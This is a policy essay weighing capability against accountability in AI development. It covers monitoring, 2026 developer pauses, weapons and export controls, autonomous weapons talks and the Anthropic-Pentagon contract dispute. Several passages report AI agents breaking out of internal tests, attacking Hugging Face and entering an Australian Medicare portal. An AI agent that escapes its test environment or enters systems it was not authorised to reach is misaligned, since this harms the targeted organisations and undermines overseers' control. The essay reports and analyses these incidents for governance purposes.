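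Another reason to start with accountability is that some of the features it requires are hard to add later. Developers should build a feature in from the beginning if adding it will be more expensive once people depend on the system, and if they won't discover the need for it until then. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma behind this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, changing it has become slow and expensive.

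Collingridge's dilemma is serious for records, because nobody can recover a log that the insurer never kept. It is probably serious for readable reasoning too, since that depends on how a developer designs and trains the model. But developers can add other features quite late, including programs like Aegis that check an agent's actions. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its most capable models. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports the company's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored models use. The dilemma is therefore a good reason to start with records and readable reasoning, but a weaker reason to delay a system until every safeguard is ready.

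Accountability also helps organisations correct their mistakes. People harmed by an error often know something the organisation doesn't, and a duty to respond makes the organisation listen to them. Without that duty, errors persist and the system does worse in practice than its test scores suggest. On this argument, even someone who cares only about capability should want accountability first. Bovens lists this kind of learning among the reasons for accountability.

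Companies can argue that they already correct errors because their engineers run tests and unhappy customers leave. These pressures work well when the person harmed is a customer who can see the mistake, but less well for a loan applicant who never learns why the lender refused her, or for an Australian agency that doesn't know an American company's AI agent has entered its website. A duty to explain can also backfire if the penalties leave a company better off hiding an error than reporting it honestly.

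Jaron Lanier, a technologist known for his work on virtual reality, argues that some human has to be responsible for an AI system however autonomous it is, because law and society depend on treating people as real and responsible. "Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI," he said in a debate with Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET (Salmon, 2026, *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control*). Goertzel answered that it is "stupid" to privilege our own species morally over other complex self-organising systems. He thinks it is up to society whether to recognise an AI system as an autonomous agent, and that well-designed rules could make doing so safe.

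Goertzel and Lanier disagree less than they seem to. Goertzel is mainly concerned with the moral status of future systems, while Lanier wants to know who answers for the harm they do. A society could give an AI system moral status and still require a person to answer for it, as it often requires parents to answer for their children. In practice, the two positions conflict over Goertzel's preference for decentralised systems with many participants. Such systems may spread power more widely, but they also make it harder to find the person who should answer for a harm, as the search for the OpenClaw agent's operator showed. Lanier overstates his case, since societies survive some harms for which nobody answers. They might cope less well if unaccountable systems made a large share of decisions about loans, claims and jobs.

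Leo's view is closer to Lanier's. Leo XIV (2026) argues in *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas* that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Lanier holds a single human responsible, but on Leo's view investors and regulators are responsible too. Lopez, in *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence*, quotes Leo's demand that human intelligence always guide innovation and determine its limits. National Catholic Reporter (2026) reads the encyclical as a message to Washington and Silicon Valley that no AI system can replace human responsibility, however capable it is.

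The last argument for accountability is about consent. People should have a say in large risks that others impose on them, and the risks of advanced AI fall on many who never chose to use it. Their say means little unless someone must answer to them, so developers should establish accountability before they impose the risks. Opus Dei's *"Magnifica Humanitas," Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical* (2026) quotes Leo's complaint that while some people compete over the future of technology, most are "watching and waiting". Amodei and OpenAI both say society must have a part in these decisions.

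Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI companies should arrange this. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A developer that picks its own pace, safeguards and judges has not obtained anyone's consent, even if it picks well.

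Nobody can ask billions of people individually, so in practice governments decide for their citizens, and they may favour speed. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Trump, who won an election, dismissed new guardrails on the ground that the country needs only a "SMART PRESIDENT". The consent argument supports giving the public a decision, but it can't guarantee that the public will choose to wait. Consent through a national government also leaves out people affected in other countries. Australians, for example, had no vote on how OpenAI should test the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

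### Accountability that rises with possible harm

Most of these arguments depend on how much harm a system can do. Delay is hard to justify when a system can do little damage, but becomes easier to justify if the damage could be irreparable. Many people therefore put neither capability nor accountability first, and want accountability requirements to rise with the possible harm. At an insurer, for example, a model that drafts letters for a clerk might need only a basic log. An agent that can pay £500 might need full records and a named manager, and one that could empty the insurer's accounts might also need human approval and independent testing.

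The leading developers accept some version of this view. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards as models reach set thresholds of capability and risk. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It wants the test at the first threshold to focus on monitorability because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. That test would limit how much readable reasoning a developer could give up for more capability.

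OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to measure how close a model is to a threshold. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, so it might help to decide when a developer must stop and test a new model. But it can't determine how much accountability each use of that model needs, which also depends on the tools and data that the deployer provides. Two copies of the same model have the same perplexity even if one drafts letters and the other controls an insurer's payments.

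Safeguards that apply only at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, which both happened during OpenAI's internal tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before a company trains a model, uses it internally or sells it.

A threshold also constrains a company only if the company can't move it whenever a competitor gets close. Proportionality doesn't specify who sets the thresholds, and Karpf's objection applies to setting them as much as to a developer's choice of pace.

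### An example with numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a company can choose between two designs for a system it plans to use over the next 24 months. Design A starts at once and yields 10 units of benefit a month, with a 2 per cent chance of an accident each month. Design B has better records and controls. It starts two months late and yields 9 units a month, with a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident each month.

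If L is the cost of an accident, the expected value of each design is its total yield minus the expected cost of accidents:

A = (24 × 10) − (24 × 0.02 × L) = 240 − 0.48L

B = (22 × 9) − (22 × 0.005 × L) = 198 − 0.11L

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Yield before accidents | 240 | 198 |
| Expected number of accidents | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Value if an accident costs 50 | 216 | 192.5 |
| Value if an accident costs 400 | 48 | 154 |

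Design A is better if an accident causes a loss of 50 units, and design B is better if the loss is 400. Before accidents are counted, B yields 42 units less than A, 20 because it starts later and 22 because its monthly yield is lower. The designs tie when 0.37L = 42, where L is the loss from an accident, so L is about 114.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. B is the better choice whenever an accident costs more than the figure in the right-hand column.

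| Assumption changed | Accident cost at which the designs tie |
|---|---|
| None | 114 |
| B starts on time | 67 |
| B starts six months late | 200 |
| B's monthly accident rate is 1.5 per cent | 280 |
| The period is 48 months | 90 |
| The first accident ends the project for good | 5 |

The result depends heavily on how well B's features work. If they reduce the accident rate only from 2 to 1.5 per cent, an accident has to cost more than twice as much as before to justify them. The delay matters less when accidents are very expensive. If an accident costs 400, B could start 17 months late and still come out ahead, by 49 to 48.

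The original calculation assumes that losses simply add up, so the company pays for an accident and carries on earning 10 units a month. The last row assumes instead that the first accident stops the project permanently and that the month in which it happens yields nothing. Design A, the faster one, then has only a 62 per cent chance of lasting the whole period, compared with 90 per cent for B. A's expected yield falls from 240 to about 188 and B's from 198 to 187, so A loses almost all of its advantage even before subtracting the damage from accidents. Someone who thinks that a serious accident would end public trust in a technology, or much more than that, can therefore reject design A even if the damage would be modest.

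People also have to estimate L before any accident has happened. Suppose nine accidents in ten would cost 50 and the tenth would cost 1,000. Design A is better at the typical cost of 50, but the average cost is 145, which makes B better. The case for accountability may then depend on a rare event that nobody has seen, which is one reason people who agree about ordinary accidents still disagree about whether capability or accountability should come first.

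Finally, the company may not bear the whole cost of an accident. If an accident costs 400 and the company pays only a tenth of it, A is worth about 221 to the company and B about 194. The company will choose A, although B is worth 154 to everyone together and A only 48. Successful liability claims would make the company bear more of the cost.

### Competition and the pauses of 2026

The example leaves out rivals, who could take the company's customers during the two months that design B needs. If the competition argument is right, we should expect developers under pressure to refuse to wait. Anthropic seemed to confirm this in February 2026, when it revised its scaling policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause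 unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work that year.

| When | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days |
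| October | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the planned release |
| From November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

These delays disprove the strong claim that no developer will wait while its rivals continue. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But most of OpenAI's delays followed an incident or bad test results, when continuing would have had obvious risks of its own. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of a willingness to wait, because Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it.

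Outsiders can't easily check that account. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn, including new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading in November. However, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its filings for the share sale. Investors, unlike the public, had a way to hold the company to account, because a false statement in those filings could bring legal consequences. For that reason, even this critic believes there was some delay.

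The delay was also partial. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued, though Amodei says this will make up only some of the lost time. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related teams, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. This transfer of resources might outlast the six weeks.

Anthropic was meanwhile developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR analysis described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a company that loses six weeks to pauses in a year still makes as much progress as it would have made in about 21 months at the old rate. The pauses may have given safety staff useful time, but they did not return development to its earlier pace.

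Holding back a release is easier than holding back research. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, expected research to continue but thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from customers who misuse a model, but it would not stop agents from breaking out during internal tests.

Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI did promise to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to have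 the most influence, so it encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Amodei admits this tension but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. However, nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without the company.

Both developers now want common rules. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. If two rivals each lose six weeks, neither gains on the other, so a rule that binds both removes much of the competitive penalty for waiting. The companies can't simply agree on such a rule, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition is therefore a stronger argument for having a government set the same minimum standards for every company than for putting capability first.

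The US government has so far declined to do this. Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, reports that in September Trump described people who predicted serious harm from AI as "negative forces". China was suspicious too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American control of the field. Amodei's plan had made that reading easier by asking for both cooperation and tighter export controls.

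Some cooperation was still possible despite the refusal to slow down. The US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but the Los Angeles Times article *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that he gave no specifics and continued to describe AI as a race between the two countries.

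On 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train later ones. Anthropic had imposed a 14-day wait on itself. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that he also wants the government to be able to halt a model too powerful to contain easily. Large Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made some safety legislation more likely. With no such law yet in place, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its new model is safe enough to start training, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if it is not.

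## Whether capability that no one answers for is a weapon

People who want governments to be able to halt a dangerous AI model sometimes call it a weapon. They may mean that it is legally a weapon, that governments should control it as they control weapons, or that "weapon" is a fair moral description of power that nobody answers for. The legal claim fails because whether something is a weapon depends on what people design it for, intend to do with it and do with it. Some weapons controls suit AI systems that can break into computers, but these controls can also let companies and officials make important decisions without explaining them. The lack of accountability is most serious for autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. In November 2026 countries agreed to draft rules for these weapons, but they did not agree on whether the rules will be binding.

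### Design, intent and use

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The reviewers must decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. They ask, for instance, whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A weapon that fails the review is unlawful, but the result does not affect whether it counts as a weapon.

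The protocol does not define "weapon". The best support for treating software as one comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which Michael Schmitt and other legal experts explain how international law applies to cyber operations. It defines cyber weapons as tools that are used, designed or intended to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The manual binds no state, but its definition is broad enough to include some AI systems. It covers a model that an army trains to wreck enemy power stations, but not a general model that drafts letters. However, an army could build a copy of the general model into a system for choosing targets, and that system would probably need a review.

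Domestic laws use similar tests. Under Britain's Prevention of Crime Act 1953, an offensive weapon is an article that someone made or adapted to injure people, or that the person carrying it intends to use in that way. An ordinary kitchen knife is therefore an offensive weapon only if the person carrying it intends to injure someone with it. A US law on federal buildings comes closest to making capability enough by itself, because it also covers most objects that are "readily capable" of causing death or serious injury. But both laws concern things that people carry, and a court would struggle to apply either to a program in a data centre.

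None of these tests asks whether anyone answers for the object. The table separates the two questions.

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| It can seriously injure people | A police pistol, whose officer must justify every shot | A pistol with its serial number filed off |
| It can hardly injure anyone | An office calendar program with a named manager | A calendar program whose maker has disappeared |

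Accountability does not determine whether something is a weapon. A pistol is a weapon whether or not anyone answers for its use, and a calendar is not one in either case. The capability to cause harm is not enough to make something a weapon either. A passenger jet can kill thousands of people and is not a weapon, though the hijackers of September 2001 used four of them as weapons.

GPT-6 Astra is more like a jet than a pistol, because it can be used as a weapon but also has peaceful uses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A hospital can use this ability to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does, but an attacker who used Astra to destroy the hospital's equipment would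 be using it as a weapon.

The legal tests fit badly when an agent does harm that no person intended. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, nobody at OpenAI aimed the agents at the company. The attack was closer to an accident with dangerous equipment than to an armed assault, and the law already holds people responsible for harm caused by dangerous equipment without classifying it as a weapon.

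### The moral claim

In the self-published essay *Reframing the Stereotype of AI*, independent researcher Rangwa (2025) argues that AI is best understood as a weapon because nobody answers for it. Rangwa says it cannot be an enemy because it has no intentions of its own. Rangwa also argues that any tool becomes more dangerous as its capability grows and less dangerous as the governance around it improves. The essay describes an "accountability vacuum" in which the developer blames the user, the user blames the AI system, the regulator sets up a committee, and the victim gets nothing.

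Rangwa rightly turns attention from the machine's supposed wishes to the people who deploy it. But the essay's argument is about danger, and many dangerous things are not weapons. Good governance makes a nuclear reactor, one of Rangwa's own examples, or a pistol safer without changing what kind of thing it is. Even if Rangwa is right about the danger, it does not follow that a lack of accountability turns a tool into a weapon. Rangwa also claims, without citing cases, that victims go without a remedy in most jurisdictions. They do sometimes get one, as Jake Moffatt did when he won a small award against Air Canada.

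"Weapon" also suggests that somebody is attacking. Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses claims and no one has to respond to complaints. The insurer has great power over its customers, but it may wish them no harm. A better word for this is "domination", which the philosopher Philip Pettit uses in *Republicanism* (1997) for cases where one party can interfere in another's choices as it pleases, without having to take the other's interests into account. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could change his mind and nobody could stop him.

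The word people choose affects how they respond. If the insurer's agent is a weapon, the obvious response is to lock it up or take it away. If the problem is domination, the customer needs a right to contest the refusal before someone who can overturn it, which is the relation Bovens describes.

Calling capability that no one answers for a weapon seems fair in one kind of case, when people choose a tool because nobody can trace it to them. A government might run hacking agents through stolen accounts so that it can deny involvement, or a person with a grudge might let an anonymous agent publish attacks on an enemy. In these cases the lack of accountability is part of how the tool does harm, and whoever uses it is aiming at somebody.

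### Weapons controls and the alternatives

Governments can control AI like a weapon without first deciding that it is one, just as they already license explosives and poisons that farmers and quarries use every day. Kritski and Almeida (2026) make the strongest case for this approach in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*. They argue that once a technology gains military and strategic importance, regulating it becomes a matter of global security as well as economics, which gives states good grounds to intervene. Their precedents are nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which governments adopted because people feared what would happen without them. They also draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that people can agree more easily on which evils to avoid than on which goods to pursue.

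The Biological Weapons Convention lets a laboratory keep a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine, but not in a quantity that only a weapon would need. A regulator can't apply that quantity test directly to an AI model, because a single copy can serve both peaceful and military purposes. The regulator would have to examine what customers do with the model. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. A similar ban on military AI could fail in the same way.

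Several other controls are available, and some of them do not treat the model as a weapon.

| Control | How it could apply to an AI model | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Someone approves each customer before giving access | An approved customer may still misuse it |
| Custody | The developer guards the weights and serves the model over the internet | Nobody can recall weights that have been published or stolen |
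| Export rule | The government must permit transfers abroad or use by foreigners | Foreign developers can build their own |
| Dual-use rule | Permission depends on the purpose, with exemptions for ordinary or defensive work | People can lie about their purpose |
| Strict liability | The developer pays for harm however careful it was | It acts after the harm, and the developer may be unable to pay |

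Strict liability spares officials from having to predict which customers are dangerous, but it gives a developer too little reason to take precautions when the possible loss exceeds what the developer is worth. Suppose a firm worth £100 million sells a hacking model that has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of £1 billion. Screening customers would cost £10 million a year and cut the chance to 1 per cent, preventing £40 million of expected loss. But the firm can lose only the £100 million it has, so screening would reduce its own expected loss by just £4 million, less than the screening costs. Screening would pay for itself only if the firm were worth at least £250 million. A licensing rule that requires screening works whatever the firm is worth.

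Dual-use rules show how hard it is to write such a requirement. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, began controlling certain software for breaking into computers. Security researchers complained that the wording could stop them from warning one another about flaws. The members later exempted disclosure of vulnerabilities and responses to attacks. A control on AI hacking tools would need similar exemptions, and attackers would try to qualify for them.

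Classifying a product as a weapon does not ensure that its manufacturer answers for it either. Since 2005 a US law has protected gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns. An AI developer could conceivably accept strict licensing in return for similar protection, which might make it harder for injured people to hold the developer to account.

### Restricted access to Astra's cyber features

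OpenAI requires something like a licence to use Astra's most advanced cyber features, though no law makes it do so. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited these features to a small group of testers when it announced the model. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI planned to admit more through its Daybreak Blue programme once it was satisfied with how the model behaved.

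Individuals, companies and governments apply separately to OpenAI for Daybreak access. OpenAI offered an earlier version of the scheme with GPT-5.5, and the June 2026 terms for that version resemble the conditions on a firearm certificate. Members could not share or sell their access, and could test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. On 5 November the company introduced a specialised model, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set.

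Vetted access is easier to enforce than a gun licence, because the developer can watch how customers use the model and cut them off the same day, whereas police must go and find a gun. It also lets capability and accountability support each other. OpenAI was unwilling to give these features to everyone, so vetting lets at least some defenders use them. Defenders outside the group are left without them. A small hospital with one technician may need the help more than a bank does and be less able to prove that it deserves it.

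The largest difference from a gun licence is that the seller decides who is safe to approve. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it profits from approving applicants. OpenAI declined to name the organisations with full access, so outsiders cannot check its choices, and a victim of misuse might not know whom to ask. An independent licensing body could fix this, and making OpenAI liable for attacks by customers it approved would at least give it a reason to be strict.

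For agents that escape from the developer's own tests, a rule about custody matters more than a rule about access.

### Export rules for model weights

The US government briefly had an export rule specifically for model weights but has removed it. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that in January 2025 the Commerce Department created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Sending them abroad would require a licence, which the government would refuse by default for most countries. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The rule would therefore have loosened automatically as open models improved.

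The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule that included this category. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule formally deleted the category on 19 November 2026. The new rule mainly controls advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as closing a loophole in existing limits on shipments. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for the whole rule, since a bill to extend its powers to remote access has not become law.

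Chips suit this kind of control better than weights do, because they are physical objects that few companies make, while a thief can copy weights without the owner losing them. But the government may still restrict models after removing the category. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular leading model. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Access began to return on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

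### Secrecy and state control

Critics of weapons controls can point to those 19 days. Once officials treat a model as a weapon, they can invoke national security and may not have to explain themselves. The government was apparently concerned about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards on cyber tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the order. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the company called the order a misunderstanding. Zafar's (2026) *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* reports that the government still had not explained the controls to Anthropic when access returned. A customer in Germany or India who lost a working system had even less chance of getting an explanation.

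This is a serious objection, but weapons controls don't have to be secret. In England, people can appeal to a court if the police refuse them a firearm certificate, and an independent body investigates fatal police shootings. The secrecy in the Fable case came from the use of emergency security powers, not from licensing a dangerous tool. Some secrecy is also reasonable. If the government had published the exact method for defeating Fable's safeguards, attackers could have used it.

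A licensing system could therefore keep technical details private and still give the applicant reasons, a time limit and an appeal to a judge who can see the evidence. It could also give a parliamentary committee the list of approved users. Kritski and Almeida want something like this, since they call for democratic institutions and a role for civil society as well as state intervention. Their nuclear precedent is less encouraging, because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and most citizens had little say in the programme for decades.

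The objection is strongest where the state is also a user. The US government is one of Astra's testers, so the public cannot rely on it alone to judge whether the restrictions are good. If only governments and a few large companies have access to the most powerful hacking tools, someone independent has to be able to examine what those users do.

### The accountability gap in autonomous weapons

Some AI systems are indisputably weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot decides when to fire is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

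The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons make a just war impossible, because a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for each death. He considers three candidates for that responsibility. The designers cannot predict what a highly autonomous machine will choose, and they may have warned the army about this. The commander ordered its deployment but did not choose its targets. The machine chose the targets, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it achieves nothing. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control fully but cannot bear the blame themselves.

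Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*. A court could convict a commander who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. If the commander had no such intent, prosecutors would probably have to rely on command responsibility, which makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits autonomous weapons poorly because a machine cannot commit a crime. Victims who sued for compensation would often find that governments are immune, as are many military contractors in the United States.

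The usual reply is that people remain answerable throughout. Schmitt argued in 2013 that somebody must program the weapon and somebody must decide to use it, and that both can commit crimes in doing so. Countries at the UN have accepted part of this reply. They agree that humans must keep responsibility because machines cannot be accountable, according to Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, in Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question*.

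Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance. If the commander knew that the weapon often mistook ambulances for military trucks and sent it into a city anyway, Schmitt's reply works well. If the weapon had passed every test and made a mistake nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to convict. The same can happen when a human pilot makes an honest and reasonable mistake, but investigators can then ask the pilot what he saw.

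Like Matthias's lift, autonomous weapons leave a gap in blame more than in accountability. A state can still agree beforehand to investigate every wrongful strike, explain it publicly and compensate the victims. But there is usually no forum that can make a powerful state do this, and states were avoiding accountability long before they had autonomous weapons.

Boulanin does not think the law disappears either. He gives four reasons why it is hard to use:

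- Countries disagree about how some rules of war apply to autonomous systems.
- Unpredictable AI adds to existing disputes about when a state or a person is responsible.
- Many people contribute to the weapon, from programmers to intelligence analysts.
- Investigators may be unable to work out why the system did what it did.

He thinks logs could help trace an attack to particular people, but says their practical effects are not well understood. Designers can reduce the last two problems by making systems keep records that let investigators reconstruct an agent's actions, but they can do little about the disagreements over the law.

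The gap can also appear when a person formally approves each strike. Invezz cites reports in *The Guardian* that an Israeli system called Lavender at one stage listed up to 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described its systems as databases for analysts. If officers did approve names from such a list quickly, they were in much the same position as Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth approval request, except that the officers' approvals put people's lives at risk. Richard Moyes of the weapons campaign group Article 36 says human decisions stop being meaningful if commanders don't know where the computer's information came from or how recent it is.

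### The UN talks of November 2026

The rules of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions to protect civilians and avoid disproportionate harm to them. But no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

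These talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block a rule that most want. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations at the previous review conference. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and its partners called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol and listed the "erosion of accountability" among the dangers of waiting.

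The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a weaker result, a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries supported binding rules but the US and Russia opposed them, and that delegates replaced "negotiate" with "develop" to reach agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument the month before.

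The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would reduce the accountability gap, because a commander who can foresee what a weapon will do has no excuse for what it does. A treaty would still need a way to check each country's claims about its own software. Countries that want binding rules could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but a treaty made that way would not bind the US or Russia unless they joined.

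### Who may limit what the military does with AI

While diplomats argued about treaties, Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. It would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. As TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* explains, the company argued that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not dictate how the military operates, and insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose.

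A Pentagon strategy memo of 9 January 2026 helps explain why the department would not compromise. Invezz reports that the memo told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within six months and to deploy leading models within 30 days of their public release. It also said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo thus argues for putting capability first in the setting where mistakes are hardest to undo. It describes some of its projects only in classified annexes.

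After negotiations failed in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws.

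| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Anthropic won four of its five claims | The Pentagon won by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The label punished Anthropic for public criticism, and the company had no chance to respond | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised work |

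In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the military may choose its suppliers. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found Anthropic had no hidden access to models in national security systems. She also noted that days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology, which made little sense if he feared sabotage.

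The appeals court majority in Washington had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

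Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former security officials supported the company, warning that developers will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. But Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of its product give the government an argument for controlling it. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's statements about the threats that leading models pose.

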